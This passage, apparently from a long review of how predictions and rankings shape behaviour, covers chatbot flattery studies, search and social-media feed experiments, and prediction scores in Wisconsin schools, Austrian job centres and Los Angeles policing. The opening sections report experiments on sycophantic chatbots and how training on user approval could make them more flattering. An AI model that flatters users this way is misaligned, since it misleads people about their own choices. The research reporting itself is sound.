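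*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, added a neutral chatbot. In the experiment, 1,099 people had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The two studies measured different things, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that some of the earlier difference may have come from the critical chatbot.

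The evidence that people prefer flattery was stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

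These results show how training on approval could create a feedback loop. Users favour replies that flatter them, developers train the next model on what users favour, and the new model's replies are more flattering. The process could also amplify the preference for flattery, much as the network amplified a small bias about faces. If a developer offered only the most popular of the three chatbots, everyone would get the flattering one, including the 45% who preferred another.

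Nobody in these experiments trained a model on the participants' ratings, so the evidence for the last step comes from elsewhere, such as the training on simulated users in the previous section and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Users may do little to interrupt the process. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites recent work which found that people are unlikely to notice flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

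### How long the changes last

Most of these tasks were short. Bauer and Gill's borrowers finished in about ten minutes, and Cheng and colleagues' live chat and survey took about twenty. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know whether the bias their participants learned would last. A short randomised task is a good way to test whether a prediction can change behaviour, and in which direction, but an effect measured a minute after exposure may be gone by the next day. The effect may also be larger than in ordinary life, where people have friends, habits and other sources of advice.

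In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships and habits. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The gap between how willing they were to ask friends and family for advice and how willing they were to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller.

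Several other expected effects did not appear. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt about equally well understood by them and were equally ready to admit that they might be wrong. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the reactions participants recorded after each conversation, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks. On this evidence, flattery has small effects that last as long as people keep using the chatbot, with little sign that they build up over time.

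Real products could have larger or smaller effects. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so flattery had more chance to do harm than in an average conversation. But their chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended, whereas many commercial ones now remember their users. The final survey came at the end of the three weeks of use, so it can't show whether the effects fade once people stop.

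How much the duration of an influence matters for a feedback loop depends on where the next model's training data come from. If a platform retrains on clicks or ratings given during use, even an influence that wears off overnight will enter the data every day. If the data come from people who stopped using the system months ago, only a lasting change will reach the next model. To measure either effect directly, researchers would have to retrain a model on the behaviour it had changed, give the new version to the same people and repeat this several times.

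## Field experiments on search engines and social media feeds

Field experiments test ranking systems that people already use, while they shop or read the news as usual. A ranking can affect what people see, what they click on, and what they believe or feel, but an effect on one doesn't guarantee an effect on the others. Several experiments have drastically changed what people see while barely changing their political opinions.

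Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to change how it ranks content, and *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that they rarely get it. Some have therefore used browser extensions, small programs that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it.

### Moving a search result down the page

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. To judge such a case, it helps to know how many visitors a search engine can divert through its rankings. This is a measure of its performative power, or how far it can change people's behaviour. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power with a browser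 extension that 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024.

Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension chose an arrangement at random. On Google, it could leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the shopping boxes and advertisements. On Bing, it tested only a swap of the top two results. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The researchers excluded each volunteer's first four days, when the volunteer might still have been thinking about the experiment, and analysed 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

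| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the result lost |
|---|---|
| Google, first result moved to second place | 44% |
| Google, first result moved to third place | 63% |
| Google, second result moved to third place | 39% |
| Bing, first result moved to second place | 53% |
| Google, first result moved to second place, with shopping boxes and advertisements added | 66% |

Google's first result normally received 43% of the clicks, but only 24% when the extension moved it to second place. Whichever of the top three results the extension put first received the most clicks on average. The ranking was therefore close to performatively stable, since clicks would have tended to confirm whatever order Google used. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than either of the other two did when moved there.

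Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what this could mean for a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. If moving the site down and adding boxes and advertisements reduces those clicks by 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment also made only small changes. In the European Commission's case, an earlier experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. A search engine that made its results much worse might also lose users, so its influence over a single click may be greater than the influence it could sustain for years.

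### Ranking by engagement and ranking by what users say they want

Many feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, which serves users only if they want what they engage with. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

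The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers ordinarily vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
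| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in internal experiments that people spent more time on the platform when they had the ranked feed. The ranked feed was therefore better as measured by engagement, but users said its political tweets were less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed.

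Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user by keeping the ten tweets the user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had collected. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed.

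This result shows why choosing a target for a ranking involves a value judgement. Suppose one model perfectly predicts which tweets a user will reply to, and another perfectly predicts which tweets the user will say they want to see. The models will often rank the same tweets differently, and a platform can't choose between them on accuracy. A defender of engagement might say that people's actions are a better guide to what they want than their survey answers. A critic might reply that someone can stare at a car crash without wanting to see more of them. Both arguments consider only the reader, but the tweets also affect the people attacked in them.

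Ranking by stated preference has a drawback if it matters that people hear from the other side. Milli and colleagues reduced this drawback by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that weren't hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But it also added civility as a goal, and someone has to decide whether that goal is worth pursuing.

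The drawback might also be smaller on a real platform. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. They also cite a Facebook experiment by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own side more deliberately in politics than elsewhere. Ranking by stated preference is also difficult in practice, because few people fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, so platforms rarely know what users want to see.

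Platforms also have to decide whose preferences count. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A platform that counted everyone's preferences equally would choose a chronological feed, but it might choose an algorithmic one if it gave more weight to people who spend more time on it.

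### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt after each tweet, so their study couldn't show whether the feeling lasted. Andrew Guess and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta researchers, looked for longer-term effects on Facebook and Instagram, and published their results in *Science* in 2023. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one.

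*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and content from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, shared and commented less.

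Surveys found no significant difference between the groups in hostility to the other party or in polarisation over political issues. The groups also had similar knowledge of the election and reported voting at similar rates.

Other experiments found the same pattern. In one from the same project, researchers cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. In another, they removed all reshared posts, which reduced untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% but did not significantly affect polarisation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a newer experiment with more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users, in which researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had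 previously seen the most misinformation.

The Meta researchers and their academic partners suggested several reasons for the small effects. Three months may have been too short, persuasion is difficult during a heated election, and political news is only a small part of what people see on Facebook. People with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends who still had the ranked feed, so the algorithm could influence them indirectly.

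### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes affected the control group's feed, but Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election.

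Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected this result. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the changes reduced the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have contained about 78 without them (59/0.76), only 22% fewer than the chronological feed.

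The right correction is uncertain because the changes did not cover the whole experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. False claims may also have surged after the election, hiding part of the effect of the changes. The finding about attitudes has the same problem, since it comes from comparing a chronological feed with a ranked one that was safer than usual for some of the time. It can't show how the ordinary ranking would have affected people during that election.

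The dispute widened to research with platforms in general. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a company's data and categories makes results hard to replicate, and criticises the original papers for not mentioning the emergency changes. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics who worked on the Meta project, agree in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly reject the claim that the researchers gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the project's independence, but called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

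### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the participants in a study of an established feed have already used it. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they first use it, switching it off later may not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic "For you" feed and its chronological one. X lets users choose between the two, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

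In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

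| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The switching-off part of the experiment had about three times as many participants and could have detected smaller effects, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other one.

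To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those accounts' posts if they had switched back. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This is direct evidence of part of a feedback loop on a working platform, because the ranking changed whom people followed, which then changed what they would see even with the algorithm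 off.

The explanation is also relevant to the Facebook experiment, which tested only the effect of switching a ranked feed off. By then, participants could already have followed pages and joined groups that the algorithm had shown them. Finding no change after the feed was switched off is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm had never changed anyone.

Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign people to their original feeds. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from people who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The study also covered only one platform in one summer, and a different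 owner or a later version of the algorithm might promote different content.

### Moving hostile political posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, so some effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content. They used a language model to score political posts on X for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight features.

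In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, 1,256 X users installed an extension that could rearrange their feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, and then the researchers ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number participants saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that matched the user's politics, which raised the number they saw by 23%.

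People then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points among those who saw more. Both estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points), but chance is a less likely explanation because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Hostility between American parties has been rising for decades, and Piccardi and colleagues calculated that each effect was about as large as three years of that trend. This comparison may overstate the effects, since nobody knows whether they would have lasted even a month.

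The effects on mood were short-lived. In brief surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported similar increases in both. By the final survey, neither emotion differed significantly.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent on X, reposts or likes. This suggests that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. For example, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group, but this difference could be due to chance. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from users with very political feeds at the height of an election campaign.

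This result is compatible with that of Gauthier and colleagues, who did not find an effect on hostility between parties. They compared two feeds that both contained hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all such posts. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed algorithm's effect on people's feelings depends on what it promotes and what researchers compare it with.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

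YouTube's critics have worried that its recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. They gave some people balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones, and let everyone choose what to watch.

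Slanted recommendations had only limited effects on political opinions. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the final questions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations does not radicalise the average viewer, but weaker evidence about someone who watches every day for a year, or about a small minority who already hold extreme views and look for more.

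An experiment that finds no effect on people's opinions doesn't rule out a feedback loop. If a platform trains on viewing records, a change in what people watch changes its training data, even if their opinions stay the same.

### Effects on the people who post

Every experiment in this section changed individual users' feeds or search pages, but none changed the incentives of creators and publishers. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, November 2026), Clementson argues that this leaves out a second effect of ranking. People who post learn which messages ranking helps spread, and this gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone.

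Randomly assigning individuals to ranked or unranked feeds can't detect how ranking changes what publishers post, because both groups see posts from the same supply. In an invented example, 40% of the posts on a platform are angry because publishers have learned that anger does well in ranked feeds. If no feeds were ranked, only 20% would be angry. Ranking also moves angry posts nearer the top, so they make up 50% of what people see in a ranked feed.

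| Situation | Angry posts seen |
|---|---|
| Ranked feed, as for most users | 50% |
| Chronological feed for a few thousand users | 40% |
| Chronological feed for everyone, after publishers adapt | 20% |

An experiment on a few thousand users would find a difference of 10 percentage points. It would miss the other 20 points because publishers would have no reason to change their posts for so few readers. Economists call such indirect consequences "general equilibrium" effects. Milli and colleagues point out that both their own comparison and the one by Guess and colleagues omit these effects. If publishers had already adapted to the ranking, the chronological feeds in both studies would have contained the adapted posts.

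The political scientist Kevin Munger, commenting on the Meta studies, suggests that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. That would help explain how a platform could change public debate even though experiments on its users find only small effects. But none of these experiments measured how publishers respond, so their results aren't evidence of a large effect on what publishers produce.

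The supply-side explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Facebook results. The chronological feed nearly halved the uncivil content that people saw, but their attitudes didn't change within three months. If a change in supply affects opinions mainly through people's feeds, it would have to be larger than that, last longer or reach people when they are more impressionable. It could also affect opinions in other ways. For example, politicians and journalists who learn that anger spreads may behave differently outside the platform, where people without an account would also notice.

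### Designs that could detect a change in supply

An experiment can include publishers' responses by assigning whole communities to different rankings. For example, a platform could choose 40 towns and give everyone in half of them a chronological feed for a year. Local newspapers, politicians and clubs in those towns would then have a reason to adapt to it. Researchers would need to record what these publishers posted as well as what residents read and believed.

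Such an experiment needs far more participants, because people in the same town read the same news and tend to resemble one another. If each town has *m* participants and ρ is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from differences between towns, then

effective sample size = number of participants / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 500 participants in each of the 40 towns and a ρ of only 0.02, the divisor is about 11. The 20,000 participants would provide about as much information as 1,800 people assigned individually. Effects as small as those in the experiments on X could easily be too small to distinguish from random variation.

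Researchers could also vary the proportion of people in each town who get the new feed, say 10% in some towns and 90% in others. Comparing residents who kept the old feed in both kinds of town would show how much the ranking affects people indirectly. This wouldn't fully separate the influence of publishers from that of friends, but a record of what each posted would help. The experiment would still miss changes in what national newspapers and celebrities post, since a few towns are too small a part of their audience to influence them. To measure those changes, a platform might have to assign whole countries or languages to each feed, and there are few of those to compare.

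A platform could also assign creators, instead of readers, to two groups. It could reward one group for engagement and the other for posts that users say they value, and compare what each produces over several months. The comparison could still mislead if creators copied successful rivals in the other group. Platform-wide changes, such as Facebook's in 2018, reach every creator but leave no untreated group for comparison.

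Small artificial platforms avoid some of these problems. In Salganik and colleagues' music market, feedback could develop independently in each of the eight worlds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which the rankings changed in response to the activity of hundreds of participants. Repeating such an experiment in many separate groups would show how feedback between people and rankings develops. To study the supply of posts as well, researchers would have to let participants write them and give them a reason to want readers. Even then, volunteers who post for an hour have less reason to adapt than a newspaper whose income depends on its place in the feed.

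## Prediction scores in schools, job centres and policing

Schools, job centres and police forces use prediction scores to decide whom to help or where to send officers. A score can change what officials do, what happens to people, or only what gets recorded, as in the urn model of police patrols.

These effects are hard to measure because once officials act on a score, nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose a school flags 100 pupils as likely to drop out and offers them extra help, and 70 graduate. If the school hadn't flagged them, perhaps only 50 would have graduated, or perhaps the same 70. It might even have been 80, if the label discouraged ten of them. The school's records would look the same in each case. Comparing the flagged pupils with the rest doesn't help, because the school flagged them for being at higher risk.

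To measure a score's effect, researchers need to compare similar people who have different scores. Random assignment provides this comparison. Existing records sometimes do too, when two similar pupils fell on opposite sides of a cut-off or received different predictions from different versions of a model.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts, including test scores, absences, race, family income and the make-up of the pupil's year group. Staff could log in to a website to see each pupil's score and risk label (high, moderate or low). About 11% of pupils had the high-risk label.

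In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues followed about 215,000 pupils and found that the labels sorted them well. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

However, a high-risk label is supposed to get a pupil extra help that makes the prediction wrong, just as a hospital's warning that a patient will soon be readmitted is supposed to prompt care that prevents the readmission. The gap in graduation rates therefore can't show whether the system did any good. Schools may have ignored the warnings, or they may have acted on them and narrowed a gap that would otherwise have been wider.

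There is little direct evidence that the scores changed what schools did. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, but a login doesn't show that anyone made a different decision.

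The labels may also have done harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, as saying of children labelled high risk that "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expected less of these pupils and gave them less attention, the prediction would tend to fulfil itself. A measured effect of the labels on graduation would combine any such harm with the benefit of extra help.

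### Pupils on either side of a cut-off

To estimate that combined effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. DEWS added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and gave the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. With that margin, a pupil with a prediction of 0.754 was high risk, while one with 0.756 was moderate risk. Two such pupils are so similar that the difference in their labels is almost a matter of chance. If the label helps, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off:

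effect of the label = graduation rate just below the cut-off − graduation rate just above it

Few pupils have scores exactly at the cut-off, so the researchers took everyone within 0.01 of it, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They also checked that pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and that scores did not bunch on one side, which could have been a sign of manipulation.

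| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in graduation rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates suggest that a warning helps, but both are also consistent with no effect. A gain of 5 points would matter a great deal, because it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusion robust, although the estimate for the high-risk label halves to 2.4 points when they include everyone within 0.02 of the cut-off.

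Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't have proved the system useless. A counsellor who looked at the scores and ignored the labels would treat pupils at 0.754 and 0.756 alike. Graduation rates then wouldn't jump at the cut-off, even if the scores had guided a lot of help. The method also measures the effect only for pupils near the cut-off, and a pupil with a score of 0.3 might respond differently. A small effect of the label also doesn't mean that the help is weak. If one in five newly labelled pupils got a tutor, and tutoring raised the chance of graduating by 20 points, the label would raise it by only 4 points on average.

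Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried another test, based on a method that Celestine Mendler-Dünner and two co-authors proposed in 2022. If a prediction influences an outcome, then knowing the prediction should help forecast the outcome, even for someone who already has all the facts that went into the prediction. The researchers trained one model on the pupils' features and another on the same features plus the recorded DEWS score and label. The models' AUCs were 0.862 and 0.863, so the researchers found no sign that the predictions influenced outcomes.

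This is weak evidence, because the test works only if pupils with the same features received different predictions. Such differences arose only because the department retrained its models every year, and the models may have changed too little for the test to detect an effect.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data on each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. They used each model to pick the 11% of about 40,000 other pupils rated most at risk. Of the pupils picked using the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using the school-level model.

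The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that using it wouldn't have produced more graduates. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate, helping 4,400 pupils produces 220 extra graduates whichever model is used to choose them.

That argument assumes that help adds the same number of points for both groups. If help halved each pupil's chance of dropping out, there would be 858 extra graduates in the full model's group and 704 in the other. On the other hand, the pupils picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. To find out which is closer to the truth, the department would have needed records of what help pupils received.

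Information about schools predicts dropout so well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Identifying a school also allows help that an individual score does not suggest, such as smaller classes. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The main drawback of targeting schools is that it can miss struggling pupils in successful ones. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to places with a different social make-up, such as New York City.

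The scores are no longer available. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students.

### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort newly unemployed people by their predicted chances of finding work. The good-prospects group would be people with more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The poor-prospects group would be people with less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days of such work within two years. The service would concentrate its support on everyone in between. Supporters argued that expensive courses make little difference to people who will soon find work anyway, or to people who are unlikely to find it even with help.

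This argument treats a person's risk as a measure of how much a course would help them. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, object that nobody had properly argued for this assumption. People may have a high predicted risk partly because similar people got ineffective courses in the past. The Austrian model also lowered the predicted prospects of women who had to care for others, but not of men who did. Its designers defended this as reflecting the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. If the service had then given these women less support, it could have made their prospects even worse.

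Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, but a higher court overturned that ruling and ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the system complied with European data protection law. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the court confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions. The service had already been forced to delete the system's data by then, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

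The ruling doesn't show how the system would have affected jobseekers. Advisers with full authority might have ignored the groups or followed them almost every time. To find out, researchers would have needed records of what advisers decided with and without the prediction.

### Swiss records and simulated policies

Zezulka and Genin used Swiss data to estimate what a policy like Austria's might do. The records cover people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003, when caseworkers chose programmes at their own discretion. Zezulka and Genin limited the analysis to German-speaking areas and report results for 32,148 people.

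Some of their findings come directly from the records. About 74% of these people had no programme, 18% had a job-search programme, and fewer than 3% had vocational training or a computer course. After the start of their programme, or an equivalent date for people without one, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men stayed unemployed for at least a year.

Zezulka and Genin estimated the programmes' effects by comparing people with similar records who had been in different programmes, adjusting for how likely each person was to enter each one. By their estimates, vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programmes raised it by about 3. These figures could be wrong if caseworkers chose programmes for reasons missing from the records. The researchers reduced this danger by including information about the caseworkers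 and their assessments of each client.

Zezulka and Genin (2025) report that, in the Swiss data, high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. The programme assignments are observed, but the risks and gains are estimates. In the raw records, foreign citizens made up 36% of the jobseekers but only 20% of those on computer courses. They were also more likely than Swiss citizens to become long-term unemployed (51.5% compared with 35.7%).

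The caseworkers of 2003 had no risk scores, so scores didn't cause this pattern. But a model trained on these records would predict poor results for certain people without taking into account that they had often missed the best courses. If a job centre then refused them those courses because of their scores, the predictions would probably keep coming true.

To forecast what a new policy would do, Zezulka and Genin kept the estimated results of each programme for each kind of person and changed only who got which programme. For any group, such as women, the forecast is

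long-term unemployment = the sum, over kinds of person *x* and programmes *d*, of *s*(*x*) × *q*(*d*, *x*) × *r*(*d*, *x*)

where *s* is the share of the group who are of kind *x*, *q* is the share of those people who get programme *d* under the new policy, and *r* is the rate of long-term unemployment among similar people who took that programme in the past.

In an invented example, 50 women have recent work experience and 50 don't. Training cuts long-term unemployment from 30% to 20% among the women with experience and from 60% to 40% among those without it. If 40 women with experience and 10 without it get training, 39 of the 100 women become long-term unemployed. If all 50 places go to the women without experience, 35 do.

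The researchers simulated two ways of prioritising people. One starts with those at highest risk, much as the employment service in Flanders, Belgium, uses scores to decide whom to contact first. The other starts with those at medium risk, as in Austria's plan. Under each, the researchers assigned people either to a randomly chosen programme or to the available programme that seemed best for them. The number of places in each programme stayed the same.

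| Policy | Type of result | Long-term unemployed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices in 2003 | Observed | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Highest risk first, best programme | Simulated | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Middling risk first, best programme | Simulated | 38.6% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Highest risk first, random programme | Simulated | 40.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Middling risk first, random programme | Simulated | 40.2% | 42.3% | 38.5% |

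In these simulations, the choice of programme mattered much more than the question debated in Austria, which was who should get support. Putting people at medium risk first brought no gain in efficiency and left a slightly larger gap between women and men. When the researchers made the programmes five times larger and gave each person the best one available, long-term unemployment fell to 34.6% whether the highest-risk or the medium-risk group came first. The gap between women and men was 0.9 points with the highest-risk group first and 1.2 points with the medium-risk group first.

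Zezulka and Genin also tested risk scores that they had adjusted to treat women and men more equally. When the highest-risk people came first and got the best programmes, one adjustment widened the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men from 3.2 to 4.1 points, slightly larger than in 2003. The adjusted scores understated women's risk, so fewer women got places on effective courses.

None of the simulated policies exactly matches Austria's. The researchers defined middling risk as the 30th to 70th percentile instead of the Austrian cut-offs, and their data came from another country and from 2003. They also assumed that a course would work equally well after it expanded. If its graduates mainly took jobs that other applicants would have got, the total gain would be smaller. Finally, they assumed that the new policy wouldn't change who becomes unemployed later, so the simulation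 leaves out that feedback.

### Randomly assigned patrol maps in Los Angeles

In policing, researchers have been able to assign predictions at random. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested a crime-forecasting algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 boxes, each about 150 metres across, and the researchers encouraged them to patrol these boxes when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a police crime analyst, and officers didn't know which. Lum and Isaac later ran the same algorithm on Oakland's drug records.

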